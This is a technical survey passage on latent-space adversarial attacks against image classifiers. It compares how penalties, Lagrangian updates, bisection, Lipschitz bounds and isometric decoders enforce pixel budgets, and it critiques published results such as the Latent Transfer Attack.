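With a penalty, the search maximizes the classifier's loss minus λ times the excess, where the excess measures how far the pixel changes go beyond ε and is zero for any image within budget. The method needs no projection, so nothing alters the image after decoding and it stays in the decoder's range. But the penalty is soft, so the search can exceed the budget whenever doing so raises the loss by more than it raises the penalty.

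### Why the search can stop outside the limit

For example, a linear decoder might map one latent value to one pixel by D(z) = 0.5 + 0.02z. If the original is at z = 0 and the budget is ε = 0.03, z may rise to 1.5. Suppose the classifier's loss is 4z − z²/2, which increases until z = 4. Beyond z = 1.5, each unit of z adds 0.02λ to the penalty, and the search stops where the slope of the loss, 4 − z, equals 0.02λ.

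| λ | Final z | Pixel change |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 0.08 |
| 50 | 3 | 0.06 |
| 100 | 2 | 0.04 |
| 125 or more | 1.5 | 0.03 |

A λ of 100 leaves the image a third over budget. The attacker needs a λ of at least 125, but must know how steeply the loss rises at the limit to calculate that number. If the attacker penalises the square of the excess, no finite λ is enough. The squared penalty has zero slope at the limit, where the loss is still rising, so the search always stops past the limit. It stops at a change of 0.0356 with λ = 10,000 and 0.0306 with λ = 100,000.

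None of this depends on non-linearity, but a non-linear decoder can also trap the search at a point over the budget. With D(z) = 0.5 + 0.03z + 0.06·sin z, the pixel change rises to 0.115 near z = 2.1, falls to 0.074 near z = 4.2, and then rises again. If an attack's steps carry z past 2.1, the penalty pushes it towards 4.2, where the change is more than twice the budget. Any small step from there increases the excess, so raising λ only makes it harder for the code to leave.

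Averaging the excess over all pixel values also makes the penalty weak against a few large violations. If 100 of the 196,608 values in a 256 by 256 colour image each exceed the budget by 0.5 and the rest obey it, the average excess is about 0.00025, and with λ = 10 the penalty is about 0.0025. The usual classifier loss is cross-entropy, −ln p, where p is the probability that the classifier gives to the true class. Lowering p by 0.25% of its value raises this loss by about 0.0025, which offsets the penalty for all 100 violations.

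If only the largest excess were penalised, the penalty for the same violations would be 5, which the attack could offset only by cutting p to about 1/148 of its value. But the penalty's gradient would then come from a single pixel value at each step, and correcting that value could push others over the limit.

### Penalties in trained generators

Xiao, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Generating Adversarial Examples with Adversarial Networks*, used a penalty to train AdvGAN, a network G that takes an image x and outputs a perturbation G(x) to add to it. A second network, the discriminator, learns to tell attacked images from real ones, which pushes G towards realistic results. Training minimises a weighted sum of three terms: the classifier's resistance to the attack, the discriminator's success, and a hinge term on the size of the perturbation,

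average over x of max(0, ‖G(x)‖₂ − c)

where c is the chosen L2 bound. Because this is an average over images, one image with a large excess adds little to the total. The term also applies only during training. Once trained, G produces a perturbation for any new image in a single pass, and the hinge term no longer affects its size. *PAR-AdvGAN* (2025) describes the term as one that "effectively limits" the perturbation, but a guarantee would require a fixed final operation such as clipping.

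Xiao and colleagues report their results under L-infinity budgets of 0.3 on MNIST, eight levels on CIFAR-10 and 0.01 on larger photographs. An L2 hinge cannot enforce these budgets by itself. Xiao and colleagues do not explain how they enforced them, although clipping G(x) would have been enough.

The MNIST experiments show an advantage of penalising only the part of the perturbation that exceeds the budget. With this hinge term but no discriminator, the attack succeeded on 91.1% of images. Success fell to 86.2% when the hinge was replaced with a penalty on the perturbation's whole L2 length, probably because that term also penalised changes within the budget. The full method reached 98.3%.

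Shukla and Banerjee (2023), in *Generating Adversarial Attacks in the Latent Space*, replaced the bound with a penalty. Their generator encodes an image and decodes a new one. Its training loss gives a weight of 0.1 to the classification term and 0.9 to the L1 difference between the two images, the sum of the absolute pixel changes. The L1 penalty discourages changes of any size but doesn't limit them. Shukla and Banerjee report targeted success rates of 92.9% on MNIST and 85.7% on CIFAR-10. However, they trained the classifier alongside the generator to assign the target class to generated images, so these rates don't show how well the attack would work on an independent model.

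Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, criticise this kind of fixed weight on the whole quantity and give an example where no weight works. They minimise cos x, for x between 0 and π/2, while keeping sin x at or below some limit between 0 and 1. The solution is the x at which sin x equals the limit. Minimising the weighted sum cos x + c·sin x instead gives x = π/2 for any c below 1, which breaks the limit, and x = 0 for any c above 1, which is stricter than necessary. At c = 1 both ends are equally good, and the solution between them is not a minimum.

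Ramirez and colleagues exempt classical penalty methods, which penalise only the amount by which a solution exceeds the limit. The textbook version also raises λ until the solution obeys the limit, but an attack that keeps λ fixed has no such check.

### Adjusting λ

The attacker can raise λ during a single run. *Adversarial Auto-Augment with Label Preservation* (2022) does this in a related problem, where the aim is to alter an image's internal representation as much as possible without changing its class. The method multiplies λ by about 1.6 at each of five steps, ending at 10. This adds no passes through the network, but the final λ may still be too small.

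Repeating the attack with different values of λ is more reliable but takes much more computation. Rony, Granger and colleagues (2020) note in *Augmented Lagrangian Adversarial Attacks* that the best weight can vary by orders of magnitude between images and between models. They tested Carlini and Wagner's penalty attack with up to nine rounds of 1,000 steps. On ImageNet, it took about 7,250 forward passes and as many backward passes per image. In a decoder attack, each pass would also have to go through the decoder.

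#### Treating λ as a variable

A Lagrangian method updates λ together with z. The attacker raises λ in proportion to the excess when the image is over budget, and lowers it when the image is under budget. In the one-pixel example, suppose the attacker starts at λ = 0 and, in each round, lets z settle and then adds 1,000 times the excess to λ. The values of λ are 0, 50, 80, 98 and so on towards 125, while the pixel change falls from 0.08 to 0.06, 0.048 and 0.041, approaching 0.03. The attacker no longer has to guess the right λ, but in this example the image is still over budget after any finite number of rounds.

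The updates add little computation. Ramirez and colleagues measured an overhead of about 5% in one training task and under 2% in another. By comparison, they needed seven training runs to find a suitable fixed penalty weight for a network in which at least half of the parameters had to be zero.

Jalal, Ilyas and colleagues (2017), in *The Robust Manifold Defense*, used this approach on a decoder. They attacked DefenseGAN, a defence that replaces each input with a nearby image from a generator before classifying it. For an MNIST digit x, they searched for a code z that maximised the classifier's error while

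‖G(z) − x‖₂ / 784 ≤ 0.0051

where G is the generator and 784 is the number of pixels. As written, this allows an L2 change of about 4.0. It also counts the reconstruction error, because it compares the generated image with x itself. The search starts from the code whose image is closest to x, then updates z to increase the error and λ to enforce the limit. It uses a learning rate of 10,000 for λ, so an L2 excess of 1 raises λ by about 13 per step.

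This attack reduced DefenseGAN's accuracy to 3%, compared with 55% under an earlier attack, and Jalal and colleagues report that the attacked images met the limit. They had less success enforcing a limit on CelebA faces, where they looked for pairs of codes that decoded to similar images with different classifier outputs. They set a limit of 0.0002 on the average squared difference between the images, but a Lagrangian enforced it only approximately, so they accepted pairs with differences below 0.0005. After 10,000 iterations, 7% of the pairs still exceeded this looser limit. Reconstruction error did not cause the excess, because both images in each pair came from the generator.

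#### Augmented Lagrangians and constrained solvers

An augmented Lagrangian method adds a second parameter that controls how sharply the penalty rises with the violation. Rony and colleagues adapted it to pixel attacks. They minimise the distance from the original and treat misclassification as the constraint, whereas a budgeted attack constrains the distance and optimises for misclassification. At every step, they update the multiplier (the equivalent of λ) from the slope of the penalty, using a running average to avoid sudden jumps. Every ten steps, they raise the second parameter by 20% if the attack has not yet succeeded and the violation has barely shrunk.

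On ImageNet, measured in L2, their method found smaller perturbations than the Carlini–Wagner attack with far fewer passes:

| Attack | Forward passes per image | Success | Median L2 change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini–Wagner, nine rounds | about 7,250 | 99.83% | 0.57 |
| Augmented Lagrangian, short | 100 | 100% | 0.38 |
| Augmented Lagrangian, long | 1,000 | 100% | 0.35 |

Their method returns the image with the smallest change among all those that fooled the classifier during the run, rather than the last image. A decoder attack with a budget could similarly check every decoded image and return the most damaging one within the limit. Any image it returned would obey the budget, but the search might not find one that does.

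General solvers for constrained problems are another option. *Optimization for Robustness Evaluation beyond ℓp Metrics* (2022) tests one called PWCF on learned image distances, which have no simple projection. With one loss function, 0.62% of the final images violated the limit, and with another none did. The paper counts an attack as successful only if its image obeys the limit. *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* (2023) describes PWCF as suitable for any distance that is differentiable almost everywhere. The pixel distance between D(z) and x usually meets this condition as a function of z, so PWCF could in principle handle a decoder attack, and every evaluation would run the decoder.

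No adjustment of λ helps if no latent decodes to an image within the budget. This may be true of many photographs for a budget of 8/255, since Stable Diffusion already exceeds that budget on average just by encoding and decoding an unmodified image. A Lagrangian method at least makes the problem easier to detect. Ramirez and colleagues point out that a multiplier that never stops growing is often a sign that no solution can meet the constraint.

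### Latent Transfer Attack

The Latent Transfer Attack of Shaar and colleagues keeps λ fixed at 10. With ε = 16/255 and n pixel values, it minimises

−(average loss) + 10·(1/n)·Σ max(0, |x'ᵢ − xᵢ| − 16/255)

The attack proceeds as follows:

1. Encode the image at 256 by 256 pixels with the Stable Diffusion v1.5 encoder.
2. Decode the current code and make four randomly transformed copies of the result. Each copy is between 224 and 288 pixels wide after resizing, and the crop lies near the centre, with a shift of up to 8 pixels.
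3. Average the surrogate classifier's cross-entropy loss over the copies, and add the penalty for the untransformed decoded image.
4. Update the code with one Adam step at a learning rate of 0.1.
5. After every tenth step, smooth the difference between the current code and the starting code with a small Gaussian filter.
6. After 150 steps, decode the code and return the image.

The attack uses transformations because the decoder produces larger images than most classifiers accept, and a perturbation that works only at the decoder's resolution could fail after resizing. Smoothing removes local artefacts that build up in the code. The attack smooths the code every ten steps, including after the last of its 150 Adam steps, and makes no further correction for the budget.

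Shaar and colleagues rejected hard projection because the decoder is non-linear. Their argument applies to projecting between steps and does not rule out clipping the finished image once.

The penalty is weak compared with the loss. If every pixel value changed by 32 levels, twice the budget, the penalty would be only 0.63. The attack could offset that by cutting the true class's probability to 53% of its previous value. Cross-entropy also keeps growing after the surrogate misclassifies the image, so the attack can keep gaining from larger pixel changes. Reducing the true class's probability from one in a thousand to one in ten thousand raises the loss by 2.3, although the surrogate is usually wrong in both cases. AdvGAN avoids this problem with a loss that stops falling once the target class has the highest score.

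#### What the penalty changes

The ablation includes four pairs of attacks, and the two attacks in each pair differ only in whether they use the penalty. All use ResNet-50 as the surrogate, and success is averaged over the target models.

| Random transformations | Smoothing | PSNR without → with penalty | Success without → with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 19.87 → 20.24 dB | 96.8% → 96.5% |
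| Yes | No | 19.31 → 19.76 dB | 98.1% → 98.2% |
| No | Yes | 22.98 → 23.09 dB | 82.0% → 81.9% |
| Yes | Yes | 22.06 → 22.26 dB | 90.3% → 89.9% |

In the first row, the penalty reduces the squared pixel change by about 8%. Smoothing alone halves the squared change and lowers the attack's success rate by 14.8 percentage points. Shaar and colleagues describe the penalty as acting "primarily as a quality regularizer", meaning that it improves the image somewhat without restricting the attack much. That description fits the results better than calling 16/255 a budget. They leave stricter enforcement to future work.

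### Did the attacked images obey the budget?

As derived earlier, every image within a 16/255 budget has a PSNR of at least 24.05 dB. The full attack's average falls below this floor with all three surrogates:

| Surrogate | Average PSNR | Corresponding root-mean-square change | Share of images over budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 22.26 dB | 19.7 levels | at least 7.4% |
| ResNet-152 | 21.99 dB | 20.3 levels | at least 8.6% |
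| VGG-16 | 18.75 dB | 29.4 levels | at least 22.0% |

Some images must therefore have exceeded the budget with each surrogate. The last column follows from PSNR being non-negative when pixel values lie between 0 and 1. If a share s of the images obeyed the budget, the average PSNR over all images would be at least 24.05·s. The average for ResNet-50 was 22.26, so s can be at most 22.26/24.05, or 92.6%.

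The true shares of images over budget are probably much higher than these minimums, which assume that every image over budget has a PSNR of 0 dB, like a black image turned white, and that every image within it has all its values changed by the full 16 levels. If the changes followed a bell curve with a root-mean-square of 19.7 levels, about 42% of the pixel values in an image would change by more than 16 levels.

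This calculation uses published averages and does not measure the largest pixel change. It assumes that Shaar and colleagues computed PSNR against the original image at the same scale. If they compared images after an extra resizing step, the resizing could account for part of the difference. They presumably measured the 25.98 dB for the round trip with no attack in the same way, so that figure already includes any such loss. The round trip's squared error is about 40% of the full attack's for the two ResNet surrogates but only 19% for VGG-16, so the VGG-16 result is the least likely to depend on this assumption.

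A test with different budgets also suggests that the penalty hardly restricts the attack. With ResNet-50, the success rate stayed between about 89.5% and 89.9% as ε increased from 4/255 to 32/255, while image quality became slightly worse. If the images had stayed within each budget, an eightfold increase would normally have made the attack much stronger. Shaar and colleagues instead interpret the result as showing that a smaller budget can give similar success with slightly better quality.

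The form of the penalty helps explain the result. Once a pixel change exceeds 32 levels, the gradient pushing it back is the same whether ε is 4/255 or 32/255. Lowering ε from 32/255 to 4/255 makes the penalty larger for such a change, but it alters the gradient only for changes between 4 and 32 levels.

### The comparison with pixel attacks

The pixel attacks in the same tests averaged between 24.89 and 27.82 dB, all above the floor for 16/255. These averages are consistent with that budget but do not prove every image stayed within it. Shaar and colleagues ran each attack with its recommended settings but do not state the budgets. The table compares the latent attack with the most successful pixel attack for each surrogate. P2FA and ILPD are transfer attacks that work on a classifier's internal features.

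| Surrogate | Best pixel attack | Its success and PSNR | Latent attack's success and PSNR | Squared change, latent ÷ pixel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | P2FA | 83.4%, 26.92 dB | 89.9%, 22.26 dB | 2.9 |
| ResNet-152 | P2FA | 90.6%, 26.61 dB | 92.4%, 21.99 dB | 2.9 |
| VGG-16 | ILPD | 79.3%, 24.89 dB | 98.4%, 18.75 dB | 4.1 |

The latent attack succeeded more often in every row, but it also changed the pixels much more. Its largest advantage, 19.1 percentage points, came with its largest pixel changes. The results therefore do not show that it is the stronger attack at a budget of 16/255.

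However, larger changes are unlikely to be the whole explanation. DiffAttack, the diffusion attack described earlier, also fell below the floor in these tests, averaging 22.64 to 23.31 dB, but its success rates were only 51.1% to 65.7%. How an attack changes the image clearly matters too. The latent attack's advantage on vision transformers, classifiers built differently from the surrogates, may come partly from its smooth perturbations.

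The latent attack is also slow. It took 38.14 seconds per image on a V100 graphics processor, compared with 0.53 seconds for GI-FGSM, the fastest pixel attack, and 68.42 seconds for DiffAttack. Searching for a better λ with nine complete runs would take nearly six minutes per image. The larger pixel changes were noticeable, and the eight participants in the user study judged only 19.0% of the latent attack's images to be original.

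A fairer comparison would take little extra computation. Shaar and colleagues could measure success within the stated budget by clipping each finished image to within 16/255 of its original and running the target classifiers again, with no further passes through the decoder. Or they could compare the attacks at an equal average pixel change by giving the pixel attacks a larger budget, so that their average PSNR matched the latent attack's.

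## Can the pixel limit be carried back into the latent space?

Clipping takes the decoded image out of the decoder's range, and a penalty can leave it over budget. To avoid both problems, an attacker has to find a latent code that decodes to an image within budget. Clipping the code does not achieve this, as Shaar and colleagues point out, but the attacker can decode codes to check whether their images are within budget.

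### Halving the step until the image fits

A decoder's output changes continuously, so if an allowed code decodes within budget and a proposed code doesn't, the image must cross the limit somewhere on the straight line between them. Bisection finds a crossing by repeatedly testing the midpoint, which replaces the allowed code if its image is within budget and the proposed code if it isn't. The search stops when the largest pixel change is just under ε.

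Take the decoder with a bend again, D(z) = (0.5 + 0.02z, 0.5 + 0.1·max(0, z − 1)), with ε = 0.03 and the original at z = 0. The attack proposes z = 2, which changes the second pixel by 0.10. Suppose the search accepts any image whose largest change is between 0.028 and 0.03:

| Code tried | Change in the two pixels | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.02, 0) | Within budget, try further out |
| 1.5 | (0.03, 0.05) | Over budget, try closer in |
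| 1.25 | (0.025, 0.025) | Within budget, try further out |
| 1.375 | (0.0275, 0.0375) | Over budget, try closer in |
| 1.3125 | (0.0263, 0.0313) | Over budget, try closer in |
| 1.28125 | (0.0256, 0.0281) | Accepted |

The exact limit is z = 1.3. The accepted image obeys the budget, and it comes straight from the decoder with no later change.

Čermák and Adam (2021), in *Adversarial examples by perturbing high-level features in intermediate decoder layers*, use bisection in an attack with no fixed budget. They look for the smallest image change that makes a classifier err, so they use bisection to preserve the error. To make a classifier call a dog broccoli, they start from a picture of broccoli and move towards the dog in steps. If a step would change the classifier's answer from "broccoli", they bisect back to a code that keeps it. The classifier gets every intermediate image wrong, so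 the attacker can stop at any time with a working attack.

The procedure can enforce a pixel budget if its two conditions are swapped. The attacker starts from the original image's latent code, takes steps that raise the classifier's loss, and bisects whenever any pixel value has changed by more than ε. The test can use any norm, since the search depends only on whether an image passes.

Čermák and Adam change the output of an intermediate decoder layer instead of the latent code. With BigBiGAN, an image generator that also has an encoder, changing the first intermediate layer turned a bird completely black, while changing the third was almost the same as changing pixels. Bisection works at any layer because it only compares the final image with the original.

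### The number of decoder passes

Each halving also halves the largest possible difference between the images at the two ends of the search. If L is the Lipschitz constant (the most that the decoder can stretch a latent step), s the length of the proposed step and δ the tolerance, Čermák and Adam's bound on the number of halvings is

log₂(L·s/δ)

For L = 256, a step of 1 and a tolerance of 1/255, the bound is about 16 decoder passes. In the example with the bend, the bound is log₂(0.1 × 2/0.002), or about 6.6, and the search accepted the sixth code.

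Čermák and Adam corrected the bound in the 2022 conference version of their paper. If the starting code is less than δ from the limit, the formula uses that distance instead of δ. For example, a starting code only 1/2,550 inside the limit raises the bound from 16 to about 19.

The attacker does not need to know L, because the search stops when an image meets the pixel limit. Doubling L adds only one halving. But over an attack of 150 steps, like that of Shaar and colleagues, 16 halvings per step would take 2,400 decoder passes, though none of them needs a gradient. Running the search only once, after the last step, takes 16 passes, but the attack's steps then go into improving an image that the attacker won't use, as with clipping at the end.

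### An allowed code, but not the nearest

Bisection searches only the line between two codes, so it can miss the nearest allowed code. For the linear decoder in the earlier example, bisecting from (0, 0) towards the proposed code (2, 1) ends at about (0.67, 0.33), which is 1.49 away from the proposal. The nearest allowed code is the projection, (1, 0), which is 1.41 away.

The difference can be much larger when the allowed set is in separate pieces. With D(z) = 0.5 + 0.1·sin(πz) and ε = 0.03, suppose an attack at z = 0 proposes z = 1.3. The nearest allowed code is about 1.1. Bisection tests 0.65, 0.325 and 0.1625, which all exceed the budget, and ends below 0.1 without testing any of the allowed codes around 1.

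The search can also get stuck at the limit. In the linear example, the code (1, 0) puts the first pixel at its limit of 0.03. If the next step is (1, −0.5), every point along it exceeds the budget, so bisection returns to (1, 0) and the attack makes no progress. A true projection would move the code along the limit to (1.75, −0.75). Čermák and Adam avoid getting stuck by first moving back from the limit, against the gradient of the constraint. In the example, they might retreat to (0.75, −0.25), and the same step then reaches (1.75, −0.75) without exceeding the budget. This retreat needs a backward pass through the decoder.

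The method also needs an allowed code to start from, and for a photograph there may be no known one because of reconstruction error. If both starting codes are over budget, bisecting between them is not guaranteed to find an allowed one. Čermák and Adam did not face this problem, because they measured distance from a decoded image. They generated their MNIST digits, and for ImageNet they encoded real photographs and treated the decoded versions as the originals. They acknowledge that their method can only attack images that the decoder can represent.

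Staying in the decoder's range also made their attacks larger. They compared their L2 attack with Carlini and Wagner's pixel attack on 90 generated digits. The table gives the average L2 distance from the original:

| Classifier | Attack | Pixel attack | Decoder attack | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | Untargeted | 7.85 | 15.28 | 1.9 |
| No defence | Targeted | 10.07 | 16.78 | 1.7 |
| Trained against L2 attacks | Untargeted | 22.50 | 29.06 | 1.3 |
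| Trained against L2 attacks | Targeted | 28.33 | 33.56 | 1.2 |
| Trained against L-infinity attacks | Untargeted | 19.26 | 25.44 | 1.3 |
| Trained against L-infinity attacks | Targeted | 23.51 | 29.56 | 1.3 |

Čermák and Adam define pixel values from 0 to 1. On that scale, two 28 by 28 pixel images can be at most 28 apart, but four of the distances in the table are larger, so only the ratios are informative. The ratio is smaller for the defended classifiers, perhaps because fooling them already requires changing the digit's strokes, which a decoder can also do. On a defended classifier, the pixel attack's changes also moved towards the edges of the digits.

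### A latent step that is always safe

The decoder's Lipschitz constant L gives a limit on latent steps that the attacker can apply without decoding anything. If the original is a decoded image, a latent step of at most ε/L keeps the result within the pixel budget ε. If encoding and decoding the original already moves it by a distance e, the safe step shrinks to (ε − e)/L, and no step is guaranteed to be safe once e exceeds ε.

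The usual upper bound on L is the product of each layer's maximum stretch. For eight layers that each stretch a step by at most 2, the bound is 2⁸ = 256, so an L2 budget of 0.5 allows a latent step of about 0.002. If the decoder stretches steps near this code by at most 5, a step of 0.1 would stay within the budget. An attacker who limits the step to 0.002 would then change the image by at most about 0.01, or 2% of the budget.

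The L-infinity size of a change never exceeds its L2 length, so the same constant L also works for an L-infinity budget. With ε = 8/255 and L = 256, the safe step is only about 0.0001.

An overestimate of L hurts this method much more than bisection. Using L = 256 instead of L = 5 makes the safe step 51 times shorter, but adds only about six halvings to the bound for bisection.

### Why tight constants are hard to compute

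Scaman and Virmaux (2018), in *Lipschitz regularity of deep neural networks*, measured how far the product can be from the true constant. They trained small networks with two inputs and 20 units per layer. With only two inputs, they could evaluate the stretch over a fine grid and get close to the true value:

| Layers | Product of layer stretches | Scaman and Virmaux's refined bound | Grid search |
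|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 33.04 | 21.47 | 6.56 |
| 5 | 134.4 | 72.87 | 7.1 |
| 7 | 294.6 | 130.2 | 6.51 |
| 10 | 19,248 | 2,463 | 17.1 |

With ten layers, the product was more than 1,100 times the value from the grid. The layers' most stretched directions rarely line up, and an activation function such as max(0, u) can do little to align them because it only switches values on or off. Scaman and Virmaux show that if the directions are random and each layer has one dominant stretch, every activation layer reduces the true constant by a factor of about π. Five linear layers have four activation layers between them, so the total reduction is about π⁴, or nearly 100.

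Their refined bound accounts for some of this misalignment but is still large for bigger networks. For AlexNet, an early image classifier, the product is about 36 million and the refined estimate is about 5.5 million. They could not tell how far either figure is from the true constant.

The exact constant is hard to find because of the switches. A network with max(0, u) units is linear as long as no unit switches, and its Lipschitz constant is the largest stretch over all the switch patterns that can occur. Twenty units have about a million patterns. Scaman and Virmaux proved that computing the L2 constant is NP-hard even for two layers. *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (2025) extends this to the other Lp norms, including L-infinity. It also notes that for three layers, even estimating the constant to within any fixed factor is NP-hard.

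The difficulty remains even within a small region. According to *Exactly Computing the Local Lipschitz Constant of ReLU Networks* (2020), no efficient algorithm can guarantee a close estimate of the local constant in the L1 or L-infinity norm, under a standard assumption about computation.

These results concern the worst possible networks, and good bounds exist for some real ones. *Efficient and Accurate Estimation of Lipschitz Constants for Deep Neural Networks* (2019) uses semidefinite programming, a form of convex optimisation over matrices, and reports bounds that almost match the true constant on networks trained for MNIST. In its most accurate version, the number of variables grows with the square of the number of hidden units. A single decoder layer with 64 channels at 256 by 256 pixels has about 4 million units, so the square is about 18 trillion. *ECLipsE* (2024) takes much less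 computation by working through a feed-forward network layer by layer, and its faster variant has a closed-form solution at each layer.

Such a bound helps someone who needs a guarantee for every code in a region. An attacker only needs to know about the codes the attack visits, and can check each one by decoding it.

### Steps shaped by the Jacobian

A Lipschitz radius treats every latent direction as if the decoder stretched it the most. The Jacobian J, the decoder's linear approximation at one code, shows which directions it stretches less and therefore where a longer step would fit. An optimiser can use it within a trust region, an area around the current code where it expects the approximation to be accurate. The decoder attacks described so far do not work this way, but the method would be:

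1. Compute the latent gradient of the classifier's loss.
2. Choose the step Δ that raises the loss most, according to the gradient, while the predicted image change fits the budget and Δ stays in the trust region.
3. Decode the new code and measure the actual change.
4. If the change exceeds the budget, shorten the step and shrink the trust region. If the prediction was accurate, enlarge the region.

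When an attack with an L2 budget takes its first step from a decoded original, the predicted pixel change is JΔ, where J is the decoder's Jacobian and Δ is the latent step. If the trust region doesn't restrict the step, the best direction is (JᵀJ)⁻¹g, where g is the latent gradient. JᵀJ is the pullback metric that Nazari and colleagues use.

The map (a, b) → (a², b²) stretches the two directions by factors of 4 and 1 at the point (2, 0.5). If the loss rises equally with both outputs, the latent gradient g is proportional to (4, 1), and a plain gradient step changes the first output 16 times as much as the second. The step (JᵀJ)⁻¹g, where J is the map's Jacobian, is proportional to (0.25, 1) and changes both outputs equally.

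With an L2 budget of 0.1, this step is about (0.018, 0.071), and the actual change is 0.104, which is 4% over budget. With a budget of 1, the same calculation gives a change 42% over budget. The attacker therefore still has to decode the result and perhaps bisect. To guarantee the limit without decoding, the attacker would need a bound on how fast the Jacobian changes, which is no easier to find than a tight Lipschitz constant.

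How the attacker computes each step depends on the norm. For L2, the attacker can use the conjugate gradient method, which repeatedly multiplies vectors by J and Jᵀ. Each multiplication takes roughly as much computation as one or two passes through the decoder, and the attacker never has to store J. For L-infinity, every pixel value adds two linear inequalities, as with a linear decoder, but J changes at every step. For a 256 by 256 colour image and a Stable Diffusion code of 4,096 values, J has about 805 million entries, or 3.2 gigabytes at four bytes each.

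### Decoders trained to preserve distances

A designer can instead train the decoder to stretch all short steps equally. If the decoder's Jacobian J satisfies JᵀJ = I at every code, the decoder is a local isometry, and a short latent step changes the image by the step's own length in L2. A longer step changes the image by at most its length, because the decoded path is as long as the step but may curve. An L2 budget of ε therefore allows any latent step of length up to ε.

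A decoder that stretches distances by the same amount everywhere can still be strongly non-linear. The map t → (cos t, sin t) wraps a line around a circle without stretching it. A step of 0.1 in t moves the output by just under 0.1, and a step of 2π returns it to where it began. An L2 budget is easy to enforce on this decoder because its stretch is the same everywhere.

Gropp, Atzmon and Lipman (2020), in *Isometric Autoencoders*, train towards this property with the loss

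average over z and u of (‖J(z)u‖₂ − 1)²

where u is a random latent direction of length 1. Each sample needs only the product of J with one vector, and a further backward pass gives the gradient for the decoder's weights. They tested the method on three curved surfaces in three dimensions, which the encoder had to flatten into two. They then measured how much the decoder stretched the edges of a fine latent grid, scaled so that the average stretch was 1. The standard deviation was 0.02 to 0.07 with their method and 1.29 to 1.85 with a plain autoencoder.

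Their loss limits an average, though, and an attacker looks for exceptions. Imagine a decoder with 4,096 latent values that stretches one direction by 5 and every other direction by 1, at every code. A random direction hardly ever points towards the exception, so some training losses barely register it:

| Training loss | What it compares | Loss for this decoder |
|---|---|---|
| Near-isometry, ‖JᵀJ − I‖² | Every squared stretch with 1 | 576 |
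| Scaled isometry | Every squared stretch with the average | 569 |
| Random directions, Gropp and colleagues | The stretch of a random step with 1 | about 0.00003 |
| Area preservation, Nazari and colleagues | The product of all stretches between codes | 0 |

Latent steps along that one direction would exceed an L2 budget fivefold. *On Geometry Regularization in Autoencoder Reduced-Order Models with Latent Neural ODE Dynamics* (2026) also distinguishes the first loss from the third, and notes that the third does not directly constrain all of the Jacobian's singular values. *A Geometric Perspective on Autoencoders* (2023) describes scaled isometry, which allows any common stretch instead of fixing it at 1, so the attacker has to measure that stretch before setting a latent limit.

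The two losses that are affected by the exception are also averages over codes. Computing the near-isometry loss exactly would take 4,096 products per code, so training on a code of this size would have to estimate it from random vectors. The path-length term used to train StyleGAN2, an image generator, encourages an even stretch on average but sets no maximum.

The effect on image quality was mixed. Gropp and colleagues compared how well a plain autoencoder and one trained with their full method reconstructed test images. The Fréchet Inception Distance (FID) compares two sets of images using features extracted by a neural network. Lower is better in both columns.

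| Dataset | L2 error: plain, isometric | FID: plain, isometric |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1.14, 0.99 | 4.95, 7.94 |
| CIFAR-10 | 20.16, 21.05 | 74.79, 56.04 |
| CelebA | 20.51, 19.93 | 40.53, 40.73 |

In a separate test on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST with two latent values, the reconstruction loss generally rose as the isometry terms were given more weight. Enforcing evenness also doubled the loss on Nazari and colleagues' map of the Earth.

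#### Limiting each layer

Training can also push each layer's weight matrix W towards orthogonality by penalising ‖I − WᵀW‖². *Generative Model Adversarial Training for Deep Compressed Sensing* (2021) does this to make a generator less sensitive to changes in its code. The penalty doesn't guarantee a bound, but the designer can calculate one after training by measuring each layer's largest stretch and multiplying the results. If eight layers each stretch distances by at most 1.05, and the functions between them don't increase distances, the decoder's constant is at most 1.48. An L2 budget of 0.5 then allows a latent step of 0.34 instead of 0.002.

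The paper warns that such penalties also limit what the model can learn. Gropp and colleagues argue that isometry does not limit a decoder in principle, citing a theorem that isometries can approximate any map that never increases distances. But the theorem covers all isometries, and a network with a fixed number of nearly orthogonal layers can represent far fewer. An attacker would also have to train or retrain the decoder instead of using a ready-made one as is.

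### Cosine waves instead of a decoder

A linear decoder whose columns are perpendicular and have length 1 preserves L2 distances exactly, without training. The discrete cosine transform, which writes an image as a sum of cosine waves, provides such columns. The attacker chooses a coefficient for each wave and adds the resulting pattern to the original image, so there is no reconstruction error. The pattern has the same L2 length as its coefficients, so the attacker can enforce an L2 budget by rescaling the coefficients.

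An L-infinity budget is harder to carry back into the latent space because waves can add up at one pixel. In a two-pixel image, the waves are (1, 1)/√2 and (1, −1)/√2. Coefficients of (0.04, 0) change both pixels by 0.028. Coefficients of (0.028, 0.028) have the same length but change the first pixel by 0.04 and leave the second unchanged.

In a grey image of 224 by 224 pixels, one wave with coefficient c changes no pixel by more than 2c/224. The attacker can therefore meet a budget of 8/255 by keeping the sum of the absolute coefficients below about 3.5. This limit guarantees the budget but also rules out some perturbations that the budget allows. For example, a pattern that uses the full budget at every pixel has an L2 length of 7.0, so its absolute coefficients sum to at least 7.0. The convex projection described earlier for linear decoders enforces the budget exactly.

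Keeping only the low-frequency cosine waves gives the smooth perturbations that Shaar and colleagues wanted from their decoder. But a cosine basis is not learned from photographs. A handful of these waves can only lighten and darken broad areas, while Čermák and Adam's decoder attack lengthened a bird's beak.

### A limit for each diffusion step

*AdvAD* (Li, He and colleagues, 2025) carries a pixel budget back through up to 1,000 steps of a diffusion process. Unlike the diffusion models described earlier, it uses no neural network to estimate the noise. It adds known noise n to the original x and then removes it, altering the noise slightly at each step in the direction that misleads the classifier.

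The image at step t is a mixture of picture and noise, with weights √α_t and √(1 − α_t). The process runs from t = T, where noise dominates, to t = 0, where α₀ = 1 and no noise remains. Let r_t = √(1 − α_t)/√α_t be the ratio of noise to picture, and let y_t be the image at step t divided by √α_t. One step is then

y_{t−1} = y_t − (r_t − r_{t−1})·n_t

where n_t is the noise that the process uses at that step. The starting point is y_T = x + r_T·n. If n_t = n throughout, the steps remove r_T·n in total and return exactly x.

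The attack uses n_t = n − d_t instead. Adding up all the steps gives

x' = x + Σ (r_t − r_{t−1})·d_t

The weights r_t − r_{t−1} are positive, and they add up to r_T because r₀ = 0. If the attack clips every d_t to [−ε/r_T, ε/r_T], no pixel value can change by more than r_T · ε/r_T = ε.

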